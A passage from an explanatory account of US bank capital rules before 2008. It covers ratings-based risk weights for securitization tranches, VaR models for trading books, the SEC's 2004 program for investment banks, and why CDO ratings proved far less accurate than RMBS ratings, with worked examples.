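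Banks had to use the current rating. If a rating agency cut a $100 million tranche from AAA to BB, the capital required against it rose from $1.6 million to $16 million, and every bank that owned part of the tranche had to hold more. If the original rating was too high, all of these banks would have too little capital, and after a correction they would all need more at the same time, probably when it was hard to raise.

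The March 2000 proposal had let a bank use the highest rating when the rating agencies disagreed. Commenters warned that this would encourage issuers to shop for a high rating, and the regulators agreed. The final rule used the lowest rating instead. But it required only one rating for a tranche that investors were likely to trade, so an issuer could still avoid a low rating by not seeking a second one.

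The regulators were stricter about tranches that a bank did not expect to sell. These needed public ratings from at least two rating agencies, based on the usual criteria. The requirement stemmed from a warning by Moody's that a rating agency might be tempted to inflate a rating if no investor was going to rely on it. The 1997 proposal cited a paper by Thomas McGuire, the Moody's executive who had told the SEC that rating-based rules were harming his industry. *Use of Private Sector Ratings in Regulation* (McGuire 1995) went further, giving an SEC commissioner suggestions for removing the reliance on ratings from the SEC's rules altogether.

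The rule also let a bank apply a traded tranche's rating to an unrated tranche that ranked above it, provided the lower tranche would last as long as the unrated one and the bank's supervisor was satisfied. This mattered for CDOs because a bank with an unrated super-senior tranche could use the rating of the AAA tranche below it and hold $1.6 million of capital for every $100 million of that super-senior tranche.

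### The limits on banks' own ratings

Large banks already graded their own risks, and the banking agencies let them use these internal ratings for one narrow purpose. A bank that sponsored a commercial-paper program could grade its own unrated promises to cover the program's losses, once it had convinced its supervisor that its grading system was adequate. The risk weight could be 100% or 200%, but no lower, however safe the bank thought the promise was.

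The supervisors justified this caution by noting that a bank whose own grades determine its capital has an incentive to choose grades that keep its capital low. The rule therefore set a minimum for promises that a bank graded itself. Even if the bank judged a promise to be as safe as an AAA security, it had to hold five times as much capital as it would for a tranche that a rating agency had rated AAA. The rule set no such minimum for grades from rating agencies, although these agencies were also private companies with a financial interest in the result.

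A bank could deal with an unrated promise in two other ways. It could use a rating agency's general grade for a whole financing program, or grading software that a rating agency had developed. Even a bank's internal system had to make assumptions at least as conservative as the rating agencies' own. All three substitutes therefore depended on the methods of the same few companies, and none gave bank supervisors an independent second opinion.

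### Residual interests

The agencies were much tougher on residual interests. A residual interest is an asset that a bank keeps after selling loans and that exposes the bank to more than its share of the losses. It usually takes losses before the investors do.

The most troublesome kind was the credit-enhancing interest-only strip. Suppose borrowers pay 10% interest on a pool of loans and investors receive 7%. The bank that sold the loans has a right to whatever is left of the other 3% after expenses and loan losses. When it sells the loans, it estimates the present value of those future payments and records it as an asset. This produces an immediate profit, which adds to the bank's capital.

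A bank could thus increase its capital by being optimistic about how many borrowers would repay. These strips usually had no active market, so nobody could check the estimate against a price. According to the preamble, banks' estimates often rested on "unwarranted assumptions", and overvalued strips made some banks look sounder than they were. Federal Financial Analytics' *Recourse and Residual Capital Rules*, a consultancy's note on the rule, links the agencies' concern to recent bank failures.

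In 1998 the agencies considered limiting interest-only strips but decided against it, partly because they saw some benefit in banks "relying on their own risk assessment and valuation tools". They changed their minds three years later, after their examiners found that the numbers they had trusted from the banks' own models could be badly wrong.

The new rule required banks to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of residual interest, unless the residual was rated BB or better. For a bank that had sold $100 million of credit-card loans and kept an unrated $10 million residual, the requirement rose from $8 million, the same as for the loans themselves, to $10 million.

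Interest-only strips could not qualify for the lower weights even with a good rating. The agencies also limited them to 25% of a bank's Tier 1 capital, or core capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. The preamble gives the example of a bank with $320 of Tier 1 capital and $100 of strips. The limit is $80, so the bank subtracts the other $20 from its capital and its assets. It then holds capital dollar for dollar against the remaining $80. The subtraction also lowers the bank's leverage ratio, which the dollar-for-dollar charge does not affect.

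Commenters complained that a bank might now need more capital for a small piece of a loan pool than for the whole pool. The agencies accepted that this could happen, but argued that investors insist on a bigger cushion when they distrust the loans, so a large residual often signals poor loans. The argument was sensible and used market information that did not depend on a rating. The agencies used such information for the riskiest pieces of a securitization but not for the much larger senior tranches.

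The rule closed the loophole for letters of credit and raised capital charges on residuals, so it was not simply deregulation. But the OCC did not expect national banks to need much more capital overall, because it predicted that lower charges on rated tranches would largely offset the higher charges on residuals.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of ordinary home loans. These have a 50% risk weight, so the bank needs 8% × 50% × $100 million, or $4 million, of capital. Now suppose the loans are securitized into the following tranches, and banks own all of them.

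| Tranche | Calculation | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| $92 million, AAA | 8% × 20% × $92 million | $1.472 million |
| $4 million, A | 8% × 50% × $4 million | $0.160 million |
| $2 million, BBB | 8% × 100% × $2 million | $0.160 million |
| $1 million, BB | 8% × 200% × $1 million | $0.160 million |
| $1 million, unrated residual | dollar for dollar | $1.000 million |
| Total | | $2.952 million |

The loans and the borrowers are the same, but the banking system now needs about $2.95 million of capital instead of $4 million. The residual has the same charge whether the bank kept it or bought it. For a buyer, the calculation starts with the whole pool and gives $4 million, but the charge is capped at the most the bank can lose, which is $1 million.

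A single bank could not get this saving by dividing up its own loans and keeping all the pieces. The accounting rules would not have treated that as a sale, so the loans would have stayed on its books and still required $4 million in capital. The agencies' texts differed slightly for institutions that kept some of the pieces. A thrift that kept a residual and had another recourse obligation on the same loans could face the full $4 million charge, whereas the banks' version of the clause applied only if the separate charges added up to more than the full amount.

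The saving was greatest for a bank that bought only the AAA tranche. That bank owned 92% of the pool and needed about $1.47 million of capital, or 37% of the charge for the whole pool. Some of this reduction was reasonable, because the loans had to lose more than $8 million before the AAA tranche lost anything. But a loss of more than 1.6% of the tranche's value would exceed the capital the rule required for it.

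The leverage ratio limited how much a bank could benefit from the low risk weight on AAA tranches. At the 5% ratio that a "well capitalized" bank needed, a $92 million tranche required $4.6 million of capital. A bank that owned only AAA tranches would have reached this limit long before the risk-based one. The low weight mainly helped banks that had room to spare under the leverage ratio but were short of risk-based capital.

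### Was the agencies' defense of ratings circular?

Several commenters objected to using ratings in capital rules. They argued that ratings had not been designed for this purpose and might not be reliable enough for it without market discipline. They also saw a conflict of interest, because a bank that wanted a low capital charge could be paying the agency whose rating determined the charge.

The regulators replied that investors rely on ratings when they decide what to buy, and that this reliance disciplines the rating agencies and makes their ratings credible. The market's reliance on ratings therefore gave the regulators confidence that they could use them too.

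This argument would be circular if investors relied on ratings only because regulators required it, and regulation certainly explains part of the demand. When the SEC was debating whether to abolish the NRSRO label, CFO magazine counted eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations that relied on NRSRO ratings.

Investors can also discipline a company only if they can switch to a competitor, and the SEC had approved very few rating agencies. Pollock (2006), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC's policy had created "a government-sponsored cartel".

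Still, the argument was not completely circular, because ratings had a fairly good record for corporate bonds and investors had reason to use them even where no rule required it. In keeping with their argument, the regulators also required a second rating when no investor was likely to rely on the first.

The new rule weakened the discipline that regulators were counting on. A tranche counted as traded if the bank could reasonably expect to sell it to unrelated investors who relied on the rating. Those investors could be other banks, which now had their own reason to want an AAA rating. A bank that cared mostly about the 20% risk weight would benefit from a generous rating, like the insurer in McGuire's junk bond story, and would not punish the rating agency for it.

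The agencies also failed to answer the objection that ratings had a different purpose. Investors may find a rating useful for choosing bonds even if it is a poor guide to how much capital a bank needs. The agencies had themselves explained in 1997 that two BBB securities could have the same expected loss but need different amounts of capital.

Investors seem to have known this as well. The 1997 proposal mentioned some evidence that they demanded higher interest on thin junior tranches, which suggests they looked at more than the rating. The 2001 rule gave thin and thick BBB tranches the same risk weight. The agencies had justified the rule by citing investors' trust in ratings, but it relied on ratings more completely than investors did.

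On the conflict of interest, the supervisors assumed that investors' demand for accurate ratings would balance issuers' demand for high ones, but there were already signs that it might not. In October 1995 the magazine Institutional Investor reported that the rating agencies were "engaged in bare-knuckle brawling for market share" in rating securitizations. It warned that if commercial pressure affected rating standards anywhere, it would be there.

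### The power to override a rating

The four agencies kept the power to replace a risk weight that did not match an asset's real risk. According to the preamble, they could use it if they found a tranche's credit rating "inappropriate". They could do this for one bank or through a general policy. Under the rule, any of them could have told its banks in 2005 to stop using the 20% weight for CDO tranches backed by subprime mortgage securities.

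It is not clear that any agency used this power against a highly rated mortgage tranche before 2008. The OCC's examiners at Citibank took the top ratings on the CDOs as a sign of low risk, so they had little reason to consider using it.

The power to reject a rating would have been hard to use in any case. A supervisor needed evidence that the rating was wrong, and the rule did not require the bank or the supervisor to collect any. An agency that acted alone would also have put its own banks at a disadvantage, and a bank could have switched to another supervisor by changing its charter. A joint decision would have avoided this problem, and the four agencies did act jointly on the rule in 2002, when they published a common set of answers to questions about it. The FDIC's *Capital Standards* (2002) announced these answers to banks.

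### What the rule left alone

For banks, the 2001 rule cut the risk weight on AAA tranches of private securities backed by home loans from 50% to 20%. These securities had no guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies that Congress had set up. Mortgage securities with that guarantee already had a 20% weight under the rules that put the 1988 Basel standards into effect in the United States, so a private security with a good enough rating now needed no more capital than one from Fannie Mae.

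This part of the rule changed little for thrifts, because OTS had already given the safest private mortgage securities a 20% risk weight. Thrifts gained more on junior tranches. The capital charge for an A-rated tranche could fall by 96%, as in the 1997 proposal's example of a $100 million pool.

The rule also left out most of what the largest banks held for trading. Securitization tranches in a trading portfolio came under the 1996 market risk rule, which used the banks' own models, although the 25% limit on interest-only strips still applied. A large bank that owned two identical AAA tranches, one of them held for trading, could therefore calculate capital for that one from the bank's own value-at-risk (VaR) model and for the other from its credit rating.

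## How did banks' own models come to set their capital?

From January 1998, large banks had to calculate the capital for their trading accounts partly from their own value-at-risk (VaR) models.

In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of international bank supervisors, proposed a standard method for measuring market risk, the risk of losing money because prices move. Banks asked to use the models they had already built, and two years later the Committee agreed. Its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) offered both methods.

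The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC issued the American version, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), in September 1996. It dropped the standard method for broad market movements, so every bank under the rule needed a model. The rule covered banks and bank holding companies whose trading positions were at least $1 billion or 10% of total assets. Hirtle (2003), in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, counted 19 such holding companies at the end of 2001, which together held 98% of trading positions in the American banking system.

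### The case for the banks' models

The three agencies argued that a bank with a large trading book could measure its risk most accurately itself, because it knew its own portfolio in detail. A bank that trades bonds, shares and currencies will rarely lose on all of them on the same day, and a model can allow for this. The agencies first planned to make banks add up the risks of each category as if the worst would happen in all of them at once. Banks objected, and the final rule let them count the benefit of diversification.

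Models were also cheap to adopt because most, if not all, of the affected national banks already had one, according to the OCC. Many commenters thought the rule would encourage banks to keep improving their models.

As with banks' own credit grades, a bank could hold less capital by building a model that underestimated its risk. The agencies required the bank to use the model in its daily management, so a bank that cheated would also be misleading its own managers. The unit that ran the model had to be independent of the traders, and the bank had to arrange an independent review every year. Supervisors could also compare the model's estimates with the daily profit or loss on trading positions, a much faster test than any they had for a bank's assessment of a ten-year loan.

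These were reasonable precautions against dishonest models. They offered less protection against a model that everyone at the bank sincerely believed.

### The formula

The capital requirement for market risk was:

capital = the higher of (yesterday's VaR) and (*m* × average VaR over the last 60 trading days) + specific-risk charge

VaR here means the loss that the portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time over ten trading days. The bank had to estimate it from at least one year of past price movements and update the data at least every three months. It could calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This shortcut works if each day's price change is unrelated to the previous day's, but the result is too low if one bad day tends to follow another.

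The multiplier *m* was normally three. Many banks thought this excessive and asked for a factor of one. The Basel Committee replied in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and that "the past is not always a good approximation of the future". The Committee thus knew the main weaknesses of VaR from the start and used the multiplier to allow for them.

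Backtesting could raise the multiplier. Every quarter the bank reviewed the last 250 trading days and counted the exceedances, the days on which it lost more than that day's one-day VaR.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | green |
| 5 | 3.40 | yellow |
| 6 | 3.50 | yellow |
| 7 | 3.65 | yellow |
| 8 | 3.75 | yellow |
| 9 | 3.85 | yellow |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | red |

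An accurate model should produce two or three exceedances a year. By chance, it will still produce five or more in about 11% of years, which is a good reason to start with a modest penalty. But the multiplier stopped at four, so the table never raised the VaR charge by more than a third, however inaccurate the model was, and any larger increase was left to the supervisor's discretion.

The table also ignored the size of the losses. A loss counted as one exceedance whether it was a dollar or a billion dollars more than the bank's VaR. Some commenters pointed this out, and the agencies answered that supervisors could take the size into account. Supervisors could also disregard exceedances caused by "regime shifts", such as a sudden abnormal change in interest rates. Disregarding them makes sense if the aim is to judge how a model performs in ordinary markets, but a bank needs its capital most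 in abnormal ones.

### The same bonds, three answers

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of AAA mortgage bonds for trading. Their price has barely moved over the past year, with a daily volatility (the standard deviation of the daily price change) of 0.05%. The bank assumes price changes follow a normal distribution, in which 1% of values fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

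- One standard deviation is 0.05% × $10 billion, or $5 million.
- One-day VaR is 2.33 × $5 million, or about $11.7 million.
- Ten-day VaR is 3.16 times that, or about $37 million.
- With a multiplier of three, the charge is about $110 million.

The bank therefore needs capital of about 1.1% of the bonds' value, before the specific-risk charge. If the year before had been turbulent, with a daily volatility of 1%, the requirement would depend on which years went into the model.

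| Data in the model | Daily volatility | One-day VaR | Ten-day VaR | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calm year | 0.05% | $11.7 million | $37 million | $110 million |
| Both years | 0.71% | $165 million | $522 million | $1.6 billion |
| The turbulent year | 1% | $233 million | $737 million | $2.2 billion |

Under the rule, a bank could use only the latest year of data and hold $110 million in capital, or use both years and hold about 14 times as much for the same bonds. The formula reflects borrowers' ability to repay their mortgages only if that has already affected the price.

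The Basel Committee had also warned that a short data window could give a very low measure of risk if it fell in an unusually long stable period. Supervisors had considered making banks calculate VaR twice, once with a short window and once with a longer one. Most American commenters on this idea complained about the cost, and the agencies dropped it because they saw no substantial benefit. In the example, a bank that had to use the higher of the two results would need an extra $1.5 billion.

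A second window would probably have helped less with real mortgage securities, because a longer window helps only if it includes a bad period, and many of the securities that mattered in 2007 were too new to have been through one.

Models also adjust slowly when volatility rises. Twenty trading days after a jump from 0.05% to 1%, a one-year window still contains 230 calm days and gives an estimate of only about 0.29%. The 60-day average in the formula further delays the increase in capital.

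Shared reliance was less obvious with VaR than with ratings, because the rule let each bank choose its statistical method and banks did not all use the same model. But banks based all their models on recent market prices, and a calm year for one bank's mortgage bonds was usually a calm year for every other bank's. The Committee's own tests suggested that the one-year minimum made different banks' VaR figures for the same positions more alike. That similarity also made the figures more likely to all be too low at the same time.

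The leverage ratio gave banks some protection. At 5%, it required $500 million of capital for these bonds, far more than the calm-year VaR charge. Market risk was also a small part of most banks' capital requirements, accounting for 1.8% of the total at the typical company in Hirtle's sample between 1998 and 2001. Citigroup, which had the largest charge, needed $2.5 billion of capital for market risk at the end of 2001, when its total assets were more than $1 trillion.

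### How ratings entered the trading book

VaR models mostly measured the effect of broad movements in interest rates, share prices, currencies and commodities. Bonds also carry specific risk, the rule's term for the risk that a price falls because of something particular to the issuer, such as a default.

The Basel Committee found that banks' models generally did not capture default risk, the risk that investors in mortgage securities most needed to worry about. Banks had also offered little evidence that their models captured the specific risk of debt securities at all. The supervisors therefore added a separate capital charge, and for most private debt they based it on credit ratings.

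| Type of debt | Time to maturity | Charge, as a share of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt of developed countries | any | 0% |
| Investment grade | 6 months or less | 0.25% |
| Investment grade | 6 to 24 months | 1% |
| Investment grade | over 24 months | 1.6% |
| Most other debt | any | 8% |

Debt usually counted as investment grade if two rating agencies had given it that rating, or if one had and no other had rated it below investment grade. A bank could also treat unrated debt as investment grade if it judged the debt to be of comparable quality and the issuer had securities listed on a recognized stock exchange.

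The specific-risk charge on the $10 billion of AAA bonds is $160 million, assuming they have more than two years to maturity. That brings the total charge to about $270 million, more than half of which depends on the rating. In calm markets, a bank that seemed to be setting its capital with a sophisticated model could be relying mostly on ratings from Moody's and S&P.

This part of the rule was also cruder than the 2001 rule for tranches outside the trading account, because it treated AAA and BBB tranches alike. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million BBB tranche that it meant to keep, but the specific-risk charge on the same tranche in its trading account was only $1.6 million. The VaR charge was added to this, but it could be small for a security whose price had moved little in the past.

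A bank could replace the rating-based charge with its own estimate if it convinced its supervisor that its model measured specific risk. Under the 1996 rule, the model-based charge had to be at least half of the standard charge. The agencies gave the example of a bank with a standard charge of $100 and a model estimate of $10 for specific risk. Multiplying the estimate by three gave $30, so the bank had to add $20 to reach the $50 minimum.

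The Basel Committee later removed this minimum from its standard, according to the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A*. Hirtle writes that by 2003 the American rule generally applied a multiplier of four to modeled specific risk. If no minimum applies and the $37 million VaR in the calm-year example already includes specific risk, the bank needs only about $147 million in capital instead of $270 million, even with a multiplier of four on the whole amount. The capital requirement then depends even more on the calm year and no longer on the rating.

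### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

The SEC adopted VaR for the large investment banks in June 2004. European law was about to require group-wide supervision, and American securities firms feared that without it they would face extra capital charges in Europe or have to set up a separate holding company there. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) created the CSE program, which let a broker-dealer calculate its capital with its own models if its parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group.

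The SEC expected the models to produce substantially smaller deductions than the old fixed haircuts. To compensate, it required firms in the program to have at least $1 billion of capital before the deductions for market and credit risk, and at least $500 million after them. A firm also had to notify the SEC if its capital before those deductions fell below $5 billion.

The SEC's VaR standard for investment banks was much the same as the one for commercial banks. It required 99% confidence, a ten-day horizon, at least one year of data, and a multiplier of at least three. The SEC said it had based these numbers on its own experience and other regulators' rules. Using a similar standard gave the investment banks' capital the same weaknesses as the commercial banks'.

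The SEC received 20 comment letters and made several concessions. It had planned to require that the year of data include periods of market stress, but one commenter pointed out that a single year might not contain any. The SEC could have required a longer period of data. Instead, it told firms to consider the effects of market stress when they built their models, which was much harder to enforce than a fixed number of years.

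The SEC also made a concession on securities with no ready market. Under the old rule, a firm that held $100 million of these had to deduct the full $100 million from its capital. The SEC had proposed to keep them out of VaR models unless it gave special permission. Commenters admitted that such securities might lack enough price history to model accurately, but asked that firms be allowed to show that their models captured the risks, and the SEC agreed. With the calm-year volatility from the earlier example, the VaR deduction for $100 million of bonds would be about $1.1 million. The SEC could add a deduction for specific risk if the model left it out.

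This was probably the most dangerous change in the rule. A security that rarely trades has few recorded price changes, so its price can look more stable than it is. The old deduction was very severe, but it didn't require anyone to guess what the security would sell for in a bad market.

Most commenters supported the plan, but one questioned the use of models if they would lower firms' capital. Under the SEC's new method, the capital a firm needed against money owed by its derivatives counterparties depended on the counterparties' credit ratings or, with the SEC's permission, on the firm's own estimates.

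Seven groups joined the program. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) explains that the SEC directly oversaw only the five investment banks and left supervision of Citigroup and JPMorgan to the Fed.

The program set no leverage limit for these groups, so the investment banks, unlike commercial banks, had no leverage ratio to fall back on if their models were wrong. Before 2004, their broker-dealers had to either keep their debt below 15 times their net capital or meet a different test, based mainly on what their customers owed them. Firms that chose the second test were already free of the 15-to-1 limit.

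### Basel II came too late

In December 2007 the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS extended the use of banks' own models from trading to lending. Under their *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), the largest banks would estimate how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. For example, if $100 million of loans have a 1% chance of default and the bank would lose 40% of any amount in default, the expected loss is $400,000. The bank would enter its estimates into the agencies' formulas, which were meant to require enough capital to cover much larger, unexpected losses.

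The American version of Basel II, the Basel Committee's revision of its 1988 standards, was compulsory for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The US agencies based it on value-at-risk techniques, but cautioned that they were not trying to produce "a statistically precise measurement of risk". They kept a ratings-based method for securitization tranches and, despite objections from commenters, the leverage ratio.

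The American Basel II rule took effect on April 1, 2008, after Citibank had honored its liquidity puts and Bear Stearns had agreed to its sale. Banks also had to go through a trial period and then transitional minimums before they could get the full benefit of any lower requirement. The rule therefore cannot explain how much capital commercial banks had when the crisis began.

Investment banks had used some of the same methods earlier. The SEC's 2004 rule required their parent companies to calculate capital monthly under the Basel standards and allowed them to use their own estimates of credit risk.

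### Which agency relied on what

The OTS took part in the 2007 rule but not in the 1996 market risk rule. Thrifts mostly made home loans, so few are likely to have had trading books large enough to matter. In September 2006 the OTS did join the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC in issuing a proposal on market risk, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*, but the agencies were still working on the final version in December 2007.

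| Agency | Ratings in its capital rules | Firms' own VaR models in its capital rules | Relied on before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | trading books from 1998, other tranches from 2002 | from 1998 (optional in 1997) | both |
| Fed | trading books from 1998, other tranches from 2002 | from 1998 (optional in 1997) | both |
| FDIC | trading books from 1998, other tranches from 2002 | from 1998 (optional in 1997) | both |
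| OTS | tranches from 2002 | none; not part of the 1996 rulemaking | ratings only |
| SEC | broker-dealers from 1975 | large investment banks from 2004 | both |

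## How wrong were the mortgage ratings, and why?

All five federal supervisors used credit ratings in their capital rules, so errors in the ratings of mortgage securities affected all five. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report. The AAA ratings on the CDOs were far less accurate than those on ordinary RMBS, mostly because of how the agencies arrived at them.

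### From a loan file to an AAA tranche

To get a rating for an RMBS, the arranger (the bank putting the deal together) sent the agency data on the loans in the pool, such as each borrower's credit score, the size of each loan relative to the house's price, and whether the borrower had documented their income. The agency generally accepted these data without checking them. An analyst then used a model to estimate how many borrowers would default and how much the lender would lose on each default after selling the house.

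expected loss = share of loans that default × share of each defaulted loan that the lender loses

If 10% of the loans in a pool default and each default costs 40% of the loan, the pool loses 4%. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, puts the consensus forecast for subprime pools in early 2007 in this range, at 3% to 5%.

An AAA tranche has to survive losses much larger than expected, so the agency repeated the calculation with harsher assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that its AAA scenario had 50% of borrowers defaulting and 46% of each defaulted loan being lost. The pool would lose 23%, so the lower tranches had to make up at least 23% of the deal, leaving up to 77% that could be rated AAA. The average cushion below AAA subprime tranches was in fact 23%. The BBB tranches were thin and near the bottom, so a loss of about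 8% on the pool was enough to wipe them out.

A CDO needed another method because its assets were tranches rather than loans. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the steps. The analyst judged each asset's chance of default, assumed how much investors would recover after a default, and assumed how strongly the assets would tend to default together. A computer then simulated the pool many times. In a common version, the Gaussian copula, each asset gets a score in each run:

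score = √*r* × *M* + √(1 − *r*) × *e*

*M* is a random number that represents the state of the economy and is the same for all the assets, while *e* is a separate random number for each asset. The asset defaults in that run if its score falls below a cutoff based on its rating. The analyst chooses *r*, between 0 and 1. At 0 the assets default independently, and at 1 all assets with the same rating default in the same runs.

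The results show how often the pool suffers a loss of any given size. If the agency allows an AAA tranche to default in one run out of 1,000, and the pool loses more than 25% in that share of runs, the tranche needs a cushion of 25%.

The SEC found in 2008 that the agencies often used their own RMBS ratings as inputs when rating CDOs. If an agency had wrongly rated a mortgage tranche as high as BBB, its CDO model therefore understated the tranche's risk. Analysts also often had to rate a CDO from a projected list of assets because its manager had not finished buying them.

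### Two bonds that default together

The choice of *r* matters most for the safest tranches. Coval et al. illustrate this with a two-bond example, which Lunn (2009) retells in *Securitization and the Financial Crisis*. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims. The senior claim pays $1 unless both bonds default, and the junior claim pays $1 only if neither defaults.

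If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. In between, with *p* for each bond's chance of default and *ρ* for the correlation between the two defaults:

probability that both default = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation between the defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
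|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two probabilities add up to 20% in every row, so correlation affects how losses are divided between the investors but not their total expected loss. An agency could therefore forecast defaults correctly but, by misjudging correlation, still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of the senior claim.

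### Why CDOs made small errors large

A second round of pooling magnifies an error in the default rate too. Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* quotes an example with 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. The bank creates ranked claims, and the tenth pays $1 if no more than nine mortgages default, which means it fails 2.82% of the time.

Suppose a CDO buys the tenth claim from each of 100 such pools and divides them in the same way. If the pools are independent, the CDO's own tenth claim would fail only about one time in 2,000. But the agency may have been slightly wrong about the mortgages.

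| | Mortgages default 5% of the time | Mortgages default 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth claim on one pool fails | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Tenth claim on the CDO fails | 0.05% | 25% |

An error of one percentage point makes the mortgage claim almost three times as likely to fail and the CDO claim several hundred times as likely. An error about correlation also does harm, because if the pools all fail together, the CDO's tenth claim fails 2.8% of the time even when the 5% figure is right.

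Mezzanine CDOs, which bought mainly BBB tranches of subprime RMBS, had this weakness. Their junior AAA tranches had an average cushion of 25%, about the same as the AAA tranches of the RMBS themselves. But the CDO's cushion consisted of BBB tranches that an 8% loss would wipe out, while the cushion in an RMBS consisted of claims on home loans. Cordell and colleagues calculate that mortgage losses had to reach five to eight times the consensus forecast before an AAA subprime tranche took any loss. If the BBB tranches failed together, losses of only 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast would make a mezzanine CDO worthless.

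The assumption of low correlation had once been more reasonable. In 1999 and 2000, mortgage securities made up only about a fifth of these CDOs' assets, and the rest included aircraft leases and franchise loans. Several of these other assets did badly in the recession that followed, so managers moved into home loans, which had done well. By 2006, subprime securities and pieces of other CDOs dominated. As this happened, the agencies changed their method and gave credit for diversification when a CDO's mortgage securities came from different dealers.

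This credit was mostly undeserved because of how dealers built the pools. The agencies gave better ratings to an RMBS with loans from many regions, so dealers spread each pool across the country. If one pool has only Californian loans and another only Ohioan loans, a slump in California hurts only the first. If each pool is half Californian and half Ohioan, the slump hurts both. Diversifying within each pool made the pools alike, so a CDO that bought from a hundred of them gained little further diversification. Most pools also contained loans made at about the same time, under the same lending standards.

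BBB subprime tranches could get into trouble even while house prices were still rising. In April 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts wrote that new BBB tranches were at risk of downgrades if house price growth slowed to 5% by the end of the year. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the median house price had risen by 50% after inflation over the five years to 2006, so BBB tranches depended on a very unusual boom continuing.

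The same tranches also appeared in many CDOs. A CDO could own part of a BBB tranche, or it could copy the tranche's risk with a credit default swap, a contract under which it paid out if the tranche lost money. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime tranches appeared 36,901 times in CDOs. Tranches worth $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO assets in this way. The agencies rated one deal at a time and had little opportunity to see how many other deals depended on the same loans.

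### Downgrades and losses

The agencies reversed themselves quickly. The first mass downgrades of subprime RMBS came in July 2007, and Moody's began downgrading CDOs in October. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities or put them on watch for a downgrade, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate investigators reported that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and 2007 were eventually cut to junk.

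A downgrade is only a change of opinion about risk, though people often cite this figure as if investors had lost 90% of their money. S&P and Fitch based their ratings on the probability of default. By that standard, a tranche that is almost certain to lose 2% of its value deserves a very low rating, even though its owner will still get 98% back.

Losses on AAA mortgage securities were much smaller than the downgrades suggest. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked RMBS that had no guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average. The subprime AAA securities had lost less than that, because they had more protection against losses than those backed by supposedly safer loans.

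For CDOs, by contrast, Cordell and colleagues estimated that investors would lose $420 billion of the $641 billion issued. Their figures cover 727 CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities issued between 1999 and 2007. Estimated losses were between 20% and 29% for CDOs issued up to 2003, 44% for those from 2004, and 84% for those from 2007. CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 made up 80% of the total value and 90% of the losses.

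| Security with an AAA rating | Average loss | Loss on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS without a guarantee | 2.3% | $2.3 million |
| CDO, senior AAA tranche | 55% | $55 million |
| CDO, junior AAA tranche | 80% | $80 million |

The 2001 rule required a bank to hold $1.6 million of capital for every $100 million of these securities outside its trading account. That was somewhat too little to cover the losses on the RMBS, although those losses arrived over several years and the RMBS paid interest in the meantime. Covering the losses on the CDO tranches would have taken more than 30 times as much capital as the rule required.

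The two studies measured losses differently, which slightly exaggerates the gap. By March 2011, 71% of the CDO losses had happened, and Cordell and colleagues estimated the rest from the value of the remaining assets. Some CDOs had also sold their assets when prices were very low. Even after a large correction, the AAA ratings on CDOs would be far less accurate than those on RMBS.

Ospina and Uhlig's result shows that the agencies did not get everything equally wrong, but the RMBS ratings were not necessarily harmless. The BBB tranches of the same pools did very badly, and CDOs had bought most of them. A bank could also run into trouble over an AAA tranche that would eventually pay in full, if the tranche's market price fell or a downgrade raised the bank's capital requirement.

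### Error or favor?

The size of the CDO losses is weak evidence that the agencies inflated ratings to keep the issuers who paid for them. The work of Coval et al. on small errors suggests that an honest agency with slightly wrong estimates could also have produced terrible ratings.

Nobody knew the right correlation for subprime securities in a national housing slump, because there had been no such slump during the market's short life. An agency that wanted more business could have picked a low number from the plausible range without lying. Its errors would have looked the same as honest ones, so they don't show whether it acted in good faith.

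Griffin and Tang examined what one of the three big agencies did after running its model, using its data on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. They first checked the model against a simple simulation of their own. The share of each deal rated AAA under their simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with the share under the agency's model. The share the agency actually rated AAA had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share under its model.

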